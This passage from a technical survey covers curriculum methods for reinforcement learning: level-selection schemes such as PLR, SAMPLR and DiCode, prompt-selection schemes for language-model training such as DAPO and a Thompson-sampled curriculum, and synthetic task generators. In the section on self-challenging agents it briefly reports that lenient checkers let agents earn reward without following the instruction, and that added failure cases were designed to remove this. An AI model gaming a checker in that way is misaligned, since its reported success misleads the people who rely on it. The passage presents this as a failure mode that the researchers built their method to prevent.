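
In one test, the learner had to pull the right one of 64 levers, for a reward of 1 if correct and −1 if not. The answer was visible on some levels and hidden on others, where the rewards were ten times larger. Guessing has a regret of about 19.7 on a hidden level but 2.0 on a visible one, so robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden levels. Its learner ended up guessing even on visible levels, where ReMiDi's always pulled the right lever. On hidden levels, both were right about once in 64 attempts, the best possible rate.

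Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to include levels whose regret cannot fall, and they say the problem has been minor in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual regret estimates are too inaccurate to concentrate training on these levels, so better estimates could make the problem more common. ReMiDi also needs to know which situations can occur on which levels, which is hard to work out in a complex environment.

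### Wrong beliefs about hidden facts

A curriculum changes how often the learner meets each situation, and the learner may assume that these frequencies match the real world. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car learning to drive on roads that occasionally have black ice. If the curriculum selects icy roads because they are difficult, the car may learn to drive too slowly in good weather. This bias matters when the learner has to guess whether there is ice, but does no harm when it can see the ice and learn separate behaviour for each case.

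In their first experiment, the learner crosses several rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. In reality the apple is correct 70% of the time, so always choosing the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. If a curriculum makes the apple correct in 80% of the training levels, the averages become 2.4 for the apple and 2.0 for the banana, and the learner will switch to the apple, even though the banana earns more in reality. With robust PLR, the training frequencies kept shifting and the learner did worse than with random levels.

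*Naive grounding* fixes this by drawing the hidden fact from its real distribution and letting the curriculum choose everything else, such as the number of rooms. This worked well in the fruit task. On icy roads, however, it means that the curriculum cannot provide extra practice on ice. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, allows the biased choice of levels and corrects the training data at each step:

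1. From what the learner has observed so far, calculate how likely each value of the hidden fact would be in the real world.
2. Draw a value from these probabilities and set up a second simulator with it, in a state consistent with those observations.
3. Carry out the learner's action in the second simulator, and train on the reward and next state that it produces.

The curriculum still determines which situations the learner encounters, but the consequences of the learner's actions occur at realistic frequencies. In equilibrium, the policy is optimal for the real distribution and also robust on rare levels.

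The table shows average returns over ten runs on simulated Formula 1 tracks with invisible ice. In the real distribution, about 6% of the track is icy on average.

| Ice on the track | Random levels | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
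| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under normal conditions and did better on very icy tracks. Robust PLR showed the learner less ice than random levels did, the opposite of the bias in the example, probably because returns are higher on clear tracks and regret grows with the size of the returns. SAMPLR needs the real probabilities of the hidden fact and a simulator that can reset to any state. The racing experiment used an exact second simulator, so it did not test the correction with a learned model of the world.

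### Better estimates and levels built during play

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, derive an estimate from chances that the learner wasted. If the environment is deterministic and V gives the exact expected return of the current policy, then

Regret ≥ max_k [ r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k V(s_k) ] − V(s_0)

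The bracketed expression is the return from repeating the learner's first k actions and then following its current policy. The best policy must do at least as well as the best of these options. The score is high if the learner reached a promising position and then did poorly, whereas PVL is high if the learner did better than expected. The practical version, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), averages such estimates over the episode. Because a learned V may overestimate returns on impossible levels, MNA assigns a score of zero to any level the learner has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for the learner.

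Mead and colleagues tested MNA in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the learner can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route and the learner must fetch the key first. PLR did very poorly with PVL or MaxMC, and SFL also did poorly. PLR with MNA was the best of the replay methods they compared with their own generator. They suggest that learnability falls short here because it depends only on whether an attempt succeeded, not on what happened along the way.

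Their generator, DEGen, builds each part of the maze only when the learner is about to see it. It can therefore receive a reward for each part as the learner explores, which eases the problem PAIRED's generator had with a single reward at the end. DEGen did best in the key mazes, and its lead grew as the mazes expanded from 13 squares across to 17 and 21, where random drawing rarely produces the important levels. However, training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL, and every method received the same number of learner updates rather than the same training time. *SPADE*, which trains a language model to write environments, also rewards estimated regret but bases the estimate on hints.

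### Levels written as code

Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, had a language model write levels as Python programs. Their learner plays Craftax, a survival game in which it must gather resources and make tools before it can fight stronger enemies. Their method, DiCode, runs in a cycle:

1. Choose an earlier level that the learner solves at least half the time and whose existing variants, if any, it solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, levels with higher learnability are more likely to come up.
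2. Give the language model a description of that level and the learner's success rates on it and on the full game. The model describes a new level and then writes the code for it, including the starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal.
3. Discard code that fails to compile or crashes in a short trial.
4. Train on a mixture of the full game (20% of the steps), new levels and old levels. PLR's formula chooses the old ones, with learnability as the score.

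The trial run checks only that the code works, so a level's goal may still be unreachable. The learner gets a large bonus for achieving the goal. Otherwise it might collect the game's easier rewards instead, and its failures to reach the goal would make the level look too hard.

After two billion steps, DiCode had an average return of 48.55 on unseen worlds, over eight seeds. The best baseline, which had no curriculum, reached 41.59. PLR, SFL and repeated random levels did no better than that baseline, but they could choose only the layout of the terrain, while DiCode could also change the rules and the starting equipment. DiCode's learner made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which no baseline managed. The comparison is based on game steps and excludes the compute used by the 235-billion-parameter language model.

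| Version of DiCode | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
| Earlier level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model chooses only the goal | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the earlier level nor the learner's results | 41.12 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the language model could set only goals, so much of the benefit came from changing the worlds, for example by providing tools at the start and later taking them away. In the last version, a stream of new levels was not enough to beat ordinary training. However, that version removed both the learner's results and the earlier level to build on, so the experiment can't show how much of the 7.4-point drop was due to the missing learner feedback.

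## Choosing prompts while a language model trains

A language model usually trains on a fixed pool of problems with known answers. The curriculum cannot alter a problem to make it easier, so it can only select which problems to use and when. Koyluoglu groups the methods by whether this selection happens before training starts, after the model has generated its answers, or just before it generates them. The timing largely determines how many rollouts a method needs.

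### Filtering before training

POLARIS, a training recipe from 2025, filters the pool of problems by solve rate. As Koyluoglu describes it, the model attempts every problem eight times before training, and the recipe removes those the model solves every time. Training then runs in stages, and after each stage the recipe removes problems on which the model's accuracy has risen above 90%. It keeps the problems that the model always fails.

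The filter needs eight rollouts per problem at the start, however long training lasts. Its weakness is that the pool stays the same within a stage while the model changes. The measurement is also noisy. Among problems that the model solves 80% of the time, the filter permanently removes about 17% because the model happens to pass all eight attempts, although these problems would still give mixed results.

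Difficulty labels that come with a dataset require no extra compute. But in Koyluoglu's dataset, where the labels came from a stronger model, they identified only about a third of the problems that produced zero-variance groups for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Discarding groups after generation

*DAPO* uses *dynamic sampling*, which replaces zero-variance groups until the batch is full, so the selection always depends on the current model's results. If a share z of groups has zero variance, filling the batch takes on average 1/(1 − z) times as many rollouts as an ordinary step, or twice as many at z = 0.5 and ten times as many at z = 0.9. This number can rise during a run as the model learns to solve more of the prompts on every attempt.

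*DAPO* adds five changes to GRPO one at a time, ending with dynamic sampling. That last change raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of the five. But the paper adds the changes in only one order, so the gain may depend on the other four. The exam also has only 30 problems.

*Confucius3-Math* (2025), which trained a model for Chinese school mathematics, could need three to nine times as many samples per batch. Many of the extra groups had mixed results and were left over only because the batch was already full, so the developers saved them for the next batch. These answers came from a slightly older version of the model, but correcting for this made little difference.

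In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a run with dynamic sampling and eight answers per prompt reached its peak accuracy at around step 75, then did worse than a run without dynamic sampling. The paper suggests that the method may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only the inferior ones. DAPO's rule cannot do this because it keeps or drops all the answers to a prompt together, so the result may reflect a different implementation.

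Another objection is that DAPO drops hard prompts because its group size is fixed. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this limits training to a narrow band of medium difficulty. Its method keeps sampling the same prompt until it has enough correct and incorrect answers or reaches a cap. On a prompt with a solve rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success rises from 15% with eight attempts to 73% with 64. The method therefore uses extra rollouts on hard prompts, whereas DAPO uses them to find other prompts.

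Foster and colleagues' LILO also ranks the groups with mixed results and trains only on the most learnable quarter of the questions attempted. Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, it raised final accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 points and matched the baseline's best result in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps.

LILO sometimes needed more rollouts even though it took fewer training steps. With PPO on competition problems, it reached the same accuracy in 2.5 times fewer steps but generated four times as many rollouts per step, so it used about 60% more rollouts overall. It still took only about half the time, because the updates were much slower than the sampling. With GRPO, it took 1.5 times fewer steps and needed about 2.7 times as many rollouts. The extra sampling adds almost nothing in systems that already generate hundreds of answers per question, since eight attempts are enough to estimate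 learnability.

Foster and colleagues argue that more samples would not have helped the baseline, because it levelled off at a lower accuracy. However, it might have levelled off at a higher accuracy with 32 answers per question instead of eight, because fewer groups would have had zero variance.

*VI-CuRL* ranks prompts by the model's confidence instead of its success. For each generated token, it calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and divides it by the maximum possible entropy. Confidence is 1 minus the average of these values. Early in training, the method keeps only about the most confident fifth of the prompts in each batch, and it steadily raises this fraction until it keeps them all. It therefore discards about four-fifths of the rollouts at the start, but the gradient varied 20% to 45% less among the retained prompts than in the full batch.

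*VI-CuRL* matters most when no verifier is available. With a majority vote as the reward, ordinary training reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 0.1%, while training with *VI-CuRL* reached 34.2%. The difference was only 1.6 points for a seven-billion-parameter model, which did not collapse.

### Predicting before generation

A method that picks prompts before the model answers them has no rollouts to discard, but its prediction may be wrong. AdaRFT keeps a target difficulty and adjusts it so that the model's accuracy stays near a chosen level. *Actor-Curator* trains a second network to pick the problems that most improve the model. Other methods keep a separate estimate for every prompt, and Koyluoglu describes three of them:

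- GRESO skips a prompt with a probability that grows with its number of consecutive zero-variance groups.
- MoPPS draws a plausible solve rate for each prompt from a Beta distribution and picks the prompts whose draw is closest to a target near one half.
- KGPS tracks each prompt's solve rate with a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a changing quantity through noisy measurements, and picks the prompts with the highest expected learnability.

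An estimate for a single prompt improves only when that prompt comes up again. In Koyluoglu's runs, prompts came up an average of 0.03 to 0.21 times, so most estimates would never have changed. But in a run like *DAPO*'s, which samples 512 prompts per step from a pool of 17,000, a prompt would come up about every 33 steps even under uniform sampling.

The *VI-CuRL* experiments also included AdaRFT and VCRL. After generation, VCRL drops prompts with low reward variance and refills the batch from a store of earlier high-variance prompts. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks over five seeds, with rewards from a verifier.

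| Model | No curriculum | VCRL | AdaRFT | VI-CuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 31.1% | 31.0% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 15.2% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 37.2% | 40.2% | 43.0% |

VCRL did worse than no curriculum on three of the four models, and AdaRFT did worse on two. The developers of a rival method ran this comparison, so it is weak evidence that their method is better, but it does show that a curriculum that helps one model can fail on another.

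### The Thompson-sampled curriculum

Koyluoglu's own method, the Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC), groups the prompts so that each result also informs the estimate for similar ones. The untrained model attempts every problem eight times, and the problems go into nine bins according to how many attempts succeeded, from zero to eight. For each bin, TSC then tracks the *reward spread*, which is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. If k of the G answers are correct, the spread is

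σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

This is a useful quantity to track because it fixes the size of the GRPO update. Koyluoglu proves that for every group

Σ|A_i| = 2√(G(G − 1)) · σ

where A_i is the advantage of rollout i. With eight rollouts, the absolute advantages add up to about 5.0 if one answer is correct, 6.5 if two are and 7.5 if four are. A sampler that favours a large spread therefore favours the prompts that push hardest on the parameters, though the identity does not guarantee that the push is useful.

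TSC describes its belief about each bin's spread by a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. A training step works as follows:

1. For each of the P places in the batch, draw a random number from every bin's Gaussian. Take the bin with the highest number and pick one of its prompts at random.
2. Generate G rollouts for each prompt and apply the ordinary GRPO update to all of them.
3. For each group, update its bin's belief with the observed spread z:

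   v′ = v + τ,  g = v′/(v′ + R),  m ← m + g(z − m),  v ← (1 − g)v′

4. For every bin that supplied no prompt, increase v by τ, up to its starting value.

R is the noise in a single observation, and g determines how far one observation moves the mean. Each belief starts at m = 0.3 and v = 0.01, with R = 0.0356 and τ = 0.00001. If the first group from a bin has four correct answers out of eight, z is 0.5 and g is about 0.22, so the mean rises to 0.34 and the variance falls to 0.0078. Drawing at random from the beliefs, called Thompson sampling, gives bins with uncertain estimates a chance to be chosen. Step 4 increases the uncertainty about bins that have not been chosen recently, so TSC eventually chooses them again.

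In 500-step runs, 89% of draws came from the bins with three, four or five successes, which held 18% of the pool. Within these bins, TSC moved towards harder problems as the model improved. The three-success bin's share of draws rose from 22% to 35%, while the five-success bin's fell from 19% to 8%.

### Results, batch shape and learning rate

The main experiment compared TSC with uniform sampling on Qwen3-1.7B in ten batch configurations. These ranged from four prompts with four answers each up to either 32 prompts with four answers each or four prompts with 32 answers each. Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate separately for each method and configuration, trying at least three values. With two seeds per setting, there were 168 runs of 250 steps each.

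The untrained model answered 37.5% of the test problems correctly. The best configuration reached 41.6% with uniform sampling and 42.9% with TSC, so TSC increased the gain from training by about a third. TSC mainly improved reliability. Averaged over all configurations, the share of problems the model solved in all 16 attempts was 15.1% with TSC and 14.2% with uniform sampling. The share solved at least once was about the same, at 75.0% with TSC and 75.5% with uniform sampling.

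A second comparison, at eight prompts with eight answers each, included other selection methods:

| Method | Accuracy | Rollouts per step | Zero-variance groups in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 40.24% | 64 | 46% |
| Removing problems solved 0 or 8 times out of 8 | 41.22% | 64 | 18% |
| Fixed weights favouring hard but solvable bins | 41.57% | 64 | 19% |
| TSC | 42.25% | 64 | 11% |
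| DAPO | 42.51% | 137 | 0% |

DAPO matched TSC's accuracy but generated 2.1 times as many rollouts. The two fixed selections recovered between half and two thirds of TSC's gain. A single run has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points and each result averages two runs, so the difference between two methods also has a standard error of about 0.8 points. TSC's lead over uniform sampling is about 2.5 standard errors, but its lead over the fixed weights is less than one. The table is therefore good evidence that selecting prompts helps, but only weak evidence that updating the selection during training adds to the gain.

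DAPO also needs no measurements before training. In this configuration, TSC used about 18,000 fewer rollouts per run than DAPO, so it would take 17 runs to save as many rollouts as sorting the pool uses.

TSC and uniform sampling worked best with different batch shapes. Uniform sampling did best with few prompts and many answers to each, because only larger groups reduce its risk of zero variance. TSC already picks prompts likely to give mixed results, and it did best with 32 prompts and four answers each. With four prompts and four answers each, TSC was 1.36 points behind.

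TSC and uniform sampling also worked best at different learning rates. TSC's groups had 1.7 to 2.0 times as much total advantage as those of uniform sampling, and with eight prompts and eight answers per prompt, its best learning rate was eight times as high. In the configurations where both methods ran at the same rate, TSC led by an average of 0.26 points at a rate of 0.00001 and 1.31 points at 0.00002.

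TSC's lead also depended on the number of trainable parameters. All these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. When Koyluoglu doubled the number of added parameters by doubling the rank of the matrices that contain them, TSC's lead fell from 2.01 points to 0.48.

Across the ten configurations, the share of zero-variance groups that TSC removed ranged from 55% to 96% and had no correlation with the gain in accuracy. This conflicts with the usual argument for these curricula, that fewer such groups mean more learning. The variety of bins within a step predicted the gain much better, with a correlation of 0.88, but it may not be the cause. When Koyluoglu increased this variety within a single configuration, accuracy improved much less than the correlation predicted, or not at all.

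TSC also helped on programming problems, raising accuracy from 66.1% to 71.9%, compared with 70.6% for uniform sampling. On two other programming benchmarks, TSC scored slightly higher than uniform sampling on one and slightly lower on the other. For a financial research agent graded with partial credit, TSC used 45% as many rollouts to reach about the same final score as uniform sampling. Further training with TSC did not improve the score, and the experiment had only one run per method.

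### AutoTune and its guarantees

These experiments don't settle whether choosing prompts based on the model's own results can, in principle, make training more efficient. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* that it can under certain assumptions. Their algorithm, AutoTune, is based on *boosting*, a classical technique that combines many mediocre models into an accurate one by taking a vote over their outputs.

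In the first setting, a teacher can write out a correct solution to any prompt, but each demonstration is expensive. A verifier can cheaply check final answers. AutoTune trains a series of models:

1. Let the models trained so far answer new prompts, and count how many of them get each prompt right.
2. Accept or reject each prompt with a probability that depends on this count.
3. Ask the teacher for demonstrations on the accepted prompts only, and train a new model on them until it is right on at least three quarters of prompts chosen this way.
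4. Repeat, and finally let all the models vote on each answer.

AutoTune accepts a prompt with probability proportional to how much a correct answer from the next model would reduce the chance that the final vote is wrong, assuming that every later model is right with probability 3/4. With three models, for example, the second trains on every prompt that the first got wrong and on a third of those it got right. The third trains only on prompts that exactly one of the first two got right. It skips the rest, including those that both got wrong, because the vote on them is already decided.

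Let ε be the permitted error rate and d a measure of how complex the class of possible models is. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations is

d/ε without a curriculum,  d with AutoTune

For an accuracy of 99.9%, 1/ε is 1,000, so the saving in demonstrations can be very large. The verifier still has to check about d/ε prompts, but these checks take little effort, and AutoTune uses them to find the prompts where demonstrations matter.

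The second setting is closer to reinforcement learning. There is no teacher, and the algorithm has to find correct solutions by sampling from a base model. The base model's *coverage* is described by a number C, such that it produces the correct solution to every prompt with probability at least 1/C. Finding one correct solution takes about C attempts, so a weak base model has a large C. Again ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of rollouts is

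dC/ε without a curriculum,  dC + d/ε with AutoTune

With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the work required falls from 100,000d to 1,100d. Without a curriculum, the algorithm does the extra work caused by a weak base model on every prompt, and higher accuracy requires more prompts. AutoTune does this extra work only on the prompts it accepts for training, and their number hardly grows with the target accuracy.

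The verifier must never make a mistake, and the class of models must contain one that answers every prompt correctly. For the reinforcement-learning result, the models in the class must also be deterministic, each prompt must have a single correct answer, and the base model must have some chance of producing the right solution to each prompt. A more general version allows a small share of prompts that the base model has no chance of solving. The method produces a group of voting models, each trained on a fixed dataset, whereas GRPO keeps updating one model.

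Rajaraman and colleagues describe DAPO's filter as a heuristic version of AutoTune. The resemblance is loose, because DAPO generates a full group of answers before it rejects a prompt, and it rejects every prompt whose answers all fail. The theorems show that selection can greatly reduce the computation needed, but they do not predict the size of the reduction for DAPO or TSC.

### Prompts that the model never solves

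No selection rule can create a gradient on a prompt whose solve rate is exactly zero. But a run of failures does not prove that the rate is zero, or that it will stay there. The designer of a curriculum has to decide whether to drop, postpone or keep trying prompts that the model has repeatedly failed.

Researchers disagree about whether to remove tasks permanently. Koyluoglu cites MobileRL, a method for training agents to operate phones, which lowers a task's weight after two passes through the data without any reward and removes it after three more. A study of search agents kept every query, and about 20% of them went from producing the same result on every attempt to producing mixed results during training, so permanent removal could have lost many of these.

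TSC postpones the prompts in its two extreme bins, never solved and always solved, which held 51% of the pool but received only 0.3% of the draws. In principle, TSC can return to a bin once its prompts start to give mixed results. But each prompt stays in its original bin, so a few newly solvable prompts among thousands of unsolvable ones would hardly change the bin's average. Retesting a sample of the bin from time to time would find them with less compute than sorting the whole pool again.

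A correct answer to a hard prompt already has a strong effect. One success in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.47, compared with −0.35 for each failure. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) strengthens this effect by increasing the advantage of correct answers on hard prompts. This has risks, since *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that training on hard problems could become unstable when rare successes occurred. Excluding zero-variance groups from the loss and its regularising terms, including the KL penalty, reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. Training was most stable without the regularising terms.

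Neither selection method in Koyluoglu's experiments did much to extend what the model could solve. After training with either one, the model solved about 36 of the 500 test problems that it had never solved before. But two runs with the same settings differed by about 32 such problems, so the model probably solved most of the 36 by chance.

To make progress on problems that are out of reach, a learner needs easier ones that lead up to them. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, study learners that create such problems by cutting long ones into pieces. Their tasks are step-by-step computations in which the same rule applies at every step:

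s_t = π(s_(t−1), w_t)

Here s_t is the state after step t and w_t is the next input. When adding a list of numbers modulo 7, for example, the state is the running total. The state at the end of one piece is the starting state for the next, so a learner that can handle short pieces can chain them together.

Suppose a base model gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It completes ten steps correctly 35% of the time but 100 steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. Direct reinforcement learning on the long problem would need the base model to have reasonable coverage of all 100 steps. The curriculum algorithm needs coverage only of short pieces, which it builds up to the full length. In a related setting, the learner can request the correct state at any step and needs far fewer of these labels than there are steps.

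Both results require a deterministic rule and a current state that contains everything from the past that the next step depends on. Many mathematics and programming problems do not split into such steps, so a learner would first have to find a useful way to divide them.

### Practice in large training runs

Most of the experiments so far used small models and short runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training choices at a larger scale. They described each run by a curve for its accuracy R_C on held-out problems after an amount of compute C:

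R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and a larger B makes the curve steeper. These curves let the researchers distinguish methods that learn faster from methods that reach a higher final accuracy.

Their final recipe, ScaleRL, leaves zero-variance groups out of the loss. These groups have no gradient, but counting them in the average would make the update smaller. Unlike DAPO, ScaleRL doesn't replace them, so it needs no extra rollouts, but the number of useful prompts varies from step to step. ScaleRL also tracks each prompt's solve rate and permanently removes a prompt once the rate reaches 90%, on the grounds that easy prompts usually stay easy. This reasoning doesn't extend to prompts the model fails, since further training may make them solvable.

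When Khatri and colleagues tested these two rules separately on a model with eight billion parameters, each raised the estimated ceiling. They later removed the components of the full recipe one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these runs had similar ceilings and differed mainly in how quickly they approached them. They conclude that curricula mostly affect efficiency. Their evidence covers only these simple filters, and a more adaptive method might behave differently.

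Khatri and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of rollouts per step, it made almost no difference whether they used 8 or 32 answers per prompt. Koyluoglu found that the number of answers per prompt could determine which method performed best, but those comparisons used at most 128 rollouts per step, while the standard batch of Khatri and colleagues had 768.

A test by Koyluoglu on the larger Qwen3-4B also suggests that selection matters less in large batches. With 64 prompts per step and eight answers each, TSC and uniform sampling both finished at about 57.6%. With eight prompts per step, TSC reached the same accuracy with an eighth of the rollouts, while uniform sampling reached 55.7%. TSC saved compute in this test without raising the best accuracy, which agrees with the larger study, but each result comes from a single run.

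Large runs can also produce fewer zero-variance groups without discarding prompts. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes training at the scale of a hundred billion parameters, tried to make the model's answers to each prompt more varied. Wider exploration reduced the rate of zero-variance groups by 17%, and after all the changes about 5% of groups had zero variance. DAPO's sampling would need only about 5% more rollouts to replace them, compared with more than twice as many in the small experiments.

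## Writing synthetic tasks with a fixed generator

Selecting prompts does not add new ones to the pool, and people write new tasks slowly. When human-written tasks run short, a *fixed generator* can supply more. A fixed generator is a procedure that writes tasks without using the learner's results, though it may check and revise its own output.

### Instructions grown from seeds

Early generators for language models wrote examples for supervised fine-tuning, each with an instruction and an answer to imitate. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wrote 175 seed tasks by hand and used GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions, to expand them:

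1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and let it write new ones.
2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task.
3. Let GPT-3 write an input and then an answer. For classification tasks, reverse the order, because GPT-3 otherwise favours one answer. For example, its inputs for detecting grammar errors were usually grammatical.
4. Filter the results and add the rest to the pool.

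The main filter adds a new instruction to the pool only if its wording overlaps with that of every existing instruction by less than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other rules remove examples that give different answers to the same input and instructions that mention images. No filter checks whether an answer is right. The process produced 52,445 instructions. In a sample of 200, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable answer.

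Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on 119 unseen tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human annotations, scored 40.8. The original GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point, so much of the gain may come from learning the expected form of an answer. That would also explain why the gain on this benchmark levelled off after a few hundred training instructions. On a separate set of 252 instructions closer to practical use, human ratings improved up to about 16,000 training instructions. When Wang and colleagues had a later InstructGPT rewrite the answers to the same training tasks, the trained model did 10% better, a gain that comes entirely from imitating a stronger model.

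*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which rewrites existing instructions to make them harder or more varied. It began with 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, an earlier project that had used the Self-Instruct method. In each of four rounds, ChatGPT rewrote every instruction using one of six prompts, chosen at random. Five of them make the instruction harder:

- add a constraint;
- ask a deeper or broader question;
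- replace general concepts with specific ones;
- require more steps of reasoning;
- add a complicated input, such as a database or a piece of code.

The sixth prompt produces a new instruction in the same domain, about as long and difficult as the original but on a rarer subject. Most of the deepening prompts allow only 10 to 20 extra words per round, so difficulty rises gradually.

A rewrite fails if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the original, if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, or if the answer contains only punctuation and very common words. It also fails if ChatGPT's answer is under 80 words and contains "sorry", which usually means that ChatGPT could not answer the task. This last rule limits the dataset's difficulty to what ChatGPT, as the teacher, can answer.

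The four rounds produced 250,000 instructions, and ChatGPT wrote the answers. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of them, in random order, and compared it with Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 70,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Human judges gave the new model a win rate 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the researchers' test set and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test set. Both models learned from ChatGPT's answers, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that the evolved instructions were better training material than the conversations. The new model's overall ability is weaker evidence, because it also depends on the quality of ChatGPT's answers.

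Human judges preferred ChatGPT to the new model overall, but preferred the new model on the hardest instructions, by 42.9% to 35.0%. GPT-4, acting as judge, favoured ChatGPT on the hard instructions too.

Evol-Instruct uses rewriting rules written by people. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024), a model designs the rules, and the best set is then used to rewrite the whole dataset. The model's rules produced better training data than the hand-written ones for following instructions, mathematics and programming.

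### The parts of an agent task

A model can learn to imitate an answer from just the instruction and the answer, but an agent that learns by trial and error also needs an environment to act in and a way to score the result. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) generated tasks for this kind of learning in several environments, including a simulated online shop. The table simplifies an example from their prompts.

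| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The shop's database, with functions to look up and change orders |
| Starting state | A customer has received a steel water bottle |
| Instruction | Exchange the bottle for a glass one and charge the difference to a given credit card |
| Checker | Code that reads the order afterwards and tests the old item, the new item and the card |
| Example solution | The function call that makes this exchange |
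| Failure cases | Similar calls with the wrong new item or the wrong card |

The parts of a task have to agree with one another. If the order is missing from the database, the task is impossible. If the checker tests only whether an exchange took place, an agent that orders the wrong bottle earns full reward.

The method works as follows:

1. A model, Llama-3.1-8B, explores the environment with its tools, for example by looking up a customer's orders.
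2. It writes an instruction, a checker, an example solution and three failure cases.
3. A program resets the database and runs the code. The example solution must pass the checker and every failure case must fail. If not, the model sees the error and can revise the task.
4. A second copy of the model attempts the accepted tasks and trains on its successful attempts.

The copy that writes tasks never changes, so the generator stays fixed while the learner improves.

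In the shop environment, 47.7% of proposals had a checker that ran. Only 9.5% also had an example solution that passed, and 5.2% met every condition. One of the researchers inspected 50 attempts at tasks from each stage of filtering. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, but it increased the share of attempts that earned a reward without following the instruction. Lenient checkers are more likely to pass this filter because they accept almost anything, including the example solution. Adding the failure cases eliminated these false successes in the sample.

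Many attempts still failed because of a flaw in the task, usually a missing detail in the instruction. For instance, a customer might ask to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which. The example solution passes because the model that wrote it had already chosen which order to return.

### More tasks or more attempts

Zhou, Levine and colleagues trained the model on 800 synthetic tasks per environment, with about 15 attempts at each, and tested it on existing benchmark tasks in the same four environments. Its average success rate rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. More than half of that gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. In the shop, it rose only from 8.9% to 13.0%. An earlier method, in which the model proposed tasks without exploring and judged its own attempts, reached an average of 12.9%.

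In an environment for calculations with tools, the researchers also varied the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task. More attempts always improved success on the training tasks. The effect on the test tasks depended on how many training tasks there were:

- With 200 tasks, more attempts made test results slightly worse.
- With 400 tasks, they helped only marginally.
- With 800 tasks, test results improved steadily.

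Repeated practice on a small set of tasks therefore taught the model those particular tasks. This result comes from one small model in one environment, and the test tasks used the same tools as the training tasks. Training on all four environments together (23.0%) did no better than training on each separately (23.5%). The researchers read the attempts and found that the model had mainly learned facts about each environment, such as which details to ask a customer for before opening an account.

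They also compared their tasks with 800 others based on hand-written seeds that resembled the test tasks. Training on the second set gave better results, but for that set they kept only tasks on which 25% to 50% of the model's 16 answers agreed. The resemblance to the test tasks and this difficulty filter could each account for part of the difference.

### One synthetic app per task

A generator can also build the environment. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) does this for small apps inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. The real apps are slow and do not show whether an order went through correctly. An agent first attempts a task in the real app and records screenshots. A code-writing model then uses the screenshots to build a simple web app for that one task, with a local database, distracting items and a function that computes the reward from the database. Finally, a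 test script performs the ideal sequence of actions to check that it earns the reward.

They generated apps for 969 training tasks and 149 evaluation tasks, all from the WeChat ecosystem, with no task in both sets. The evaluation used both the real and the synthetic apps. The table shows how many of the 149 tasks each model completed.

| Training | Real apps | Synthetic apps |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 55 | 58 |
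| Real apps, scored by a judge model | 61 | 66 |
| Synthetic apps, scored by a judge model | 62 | 71 |
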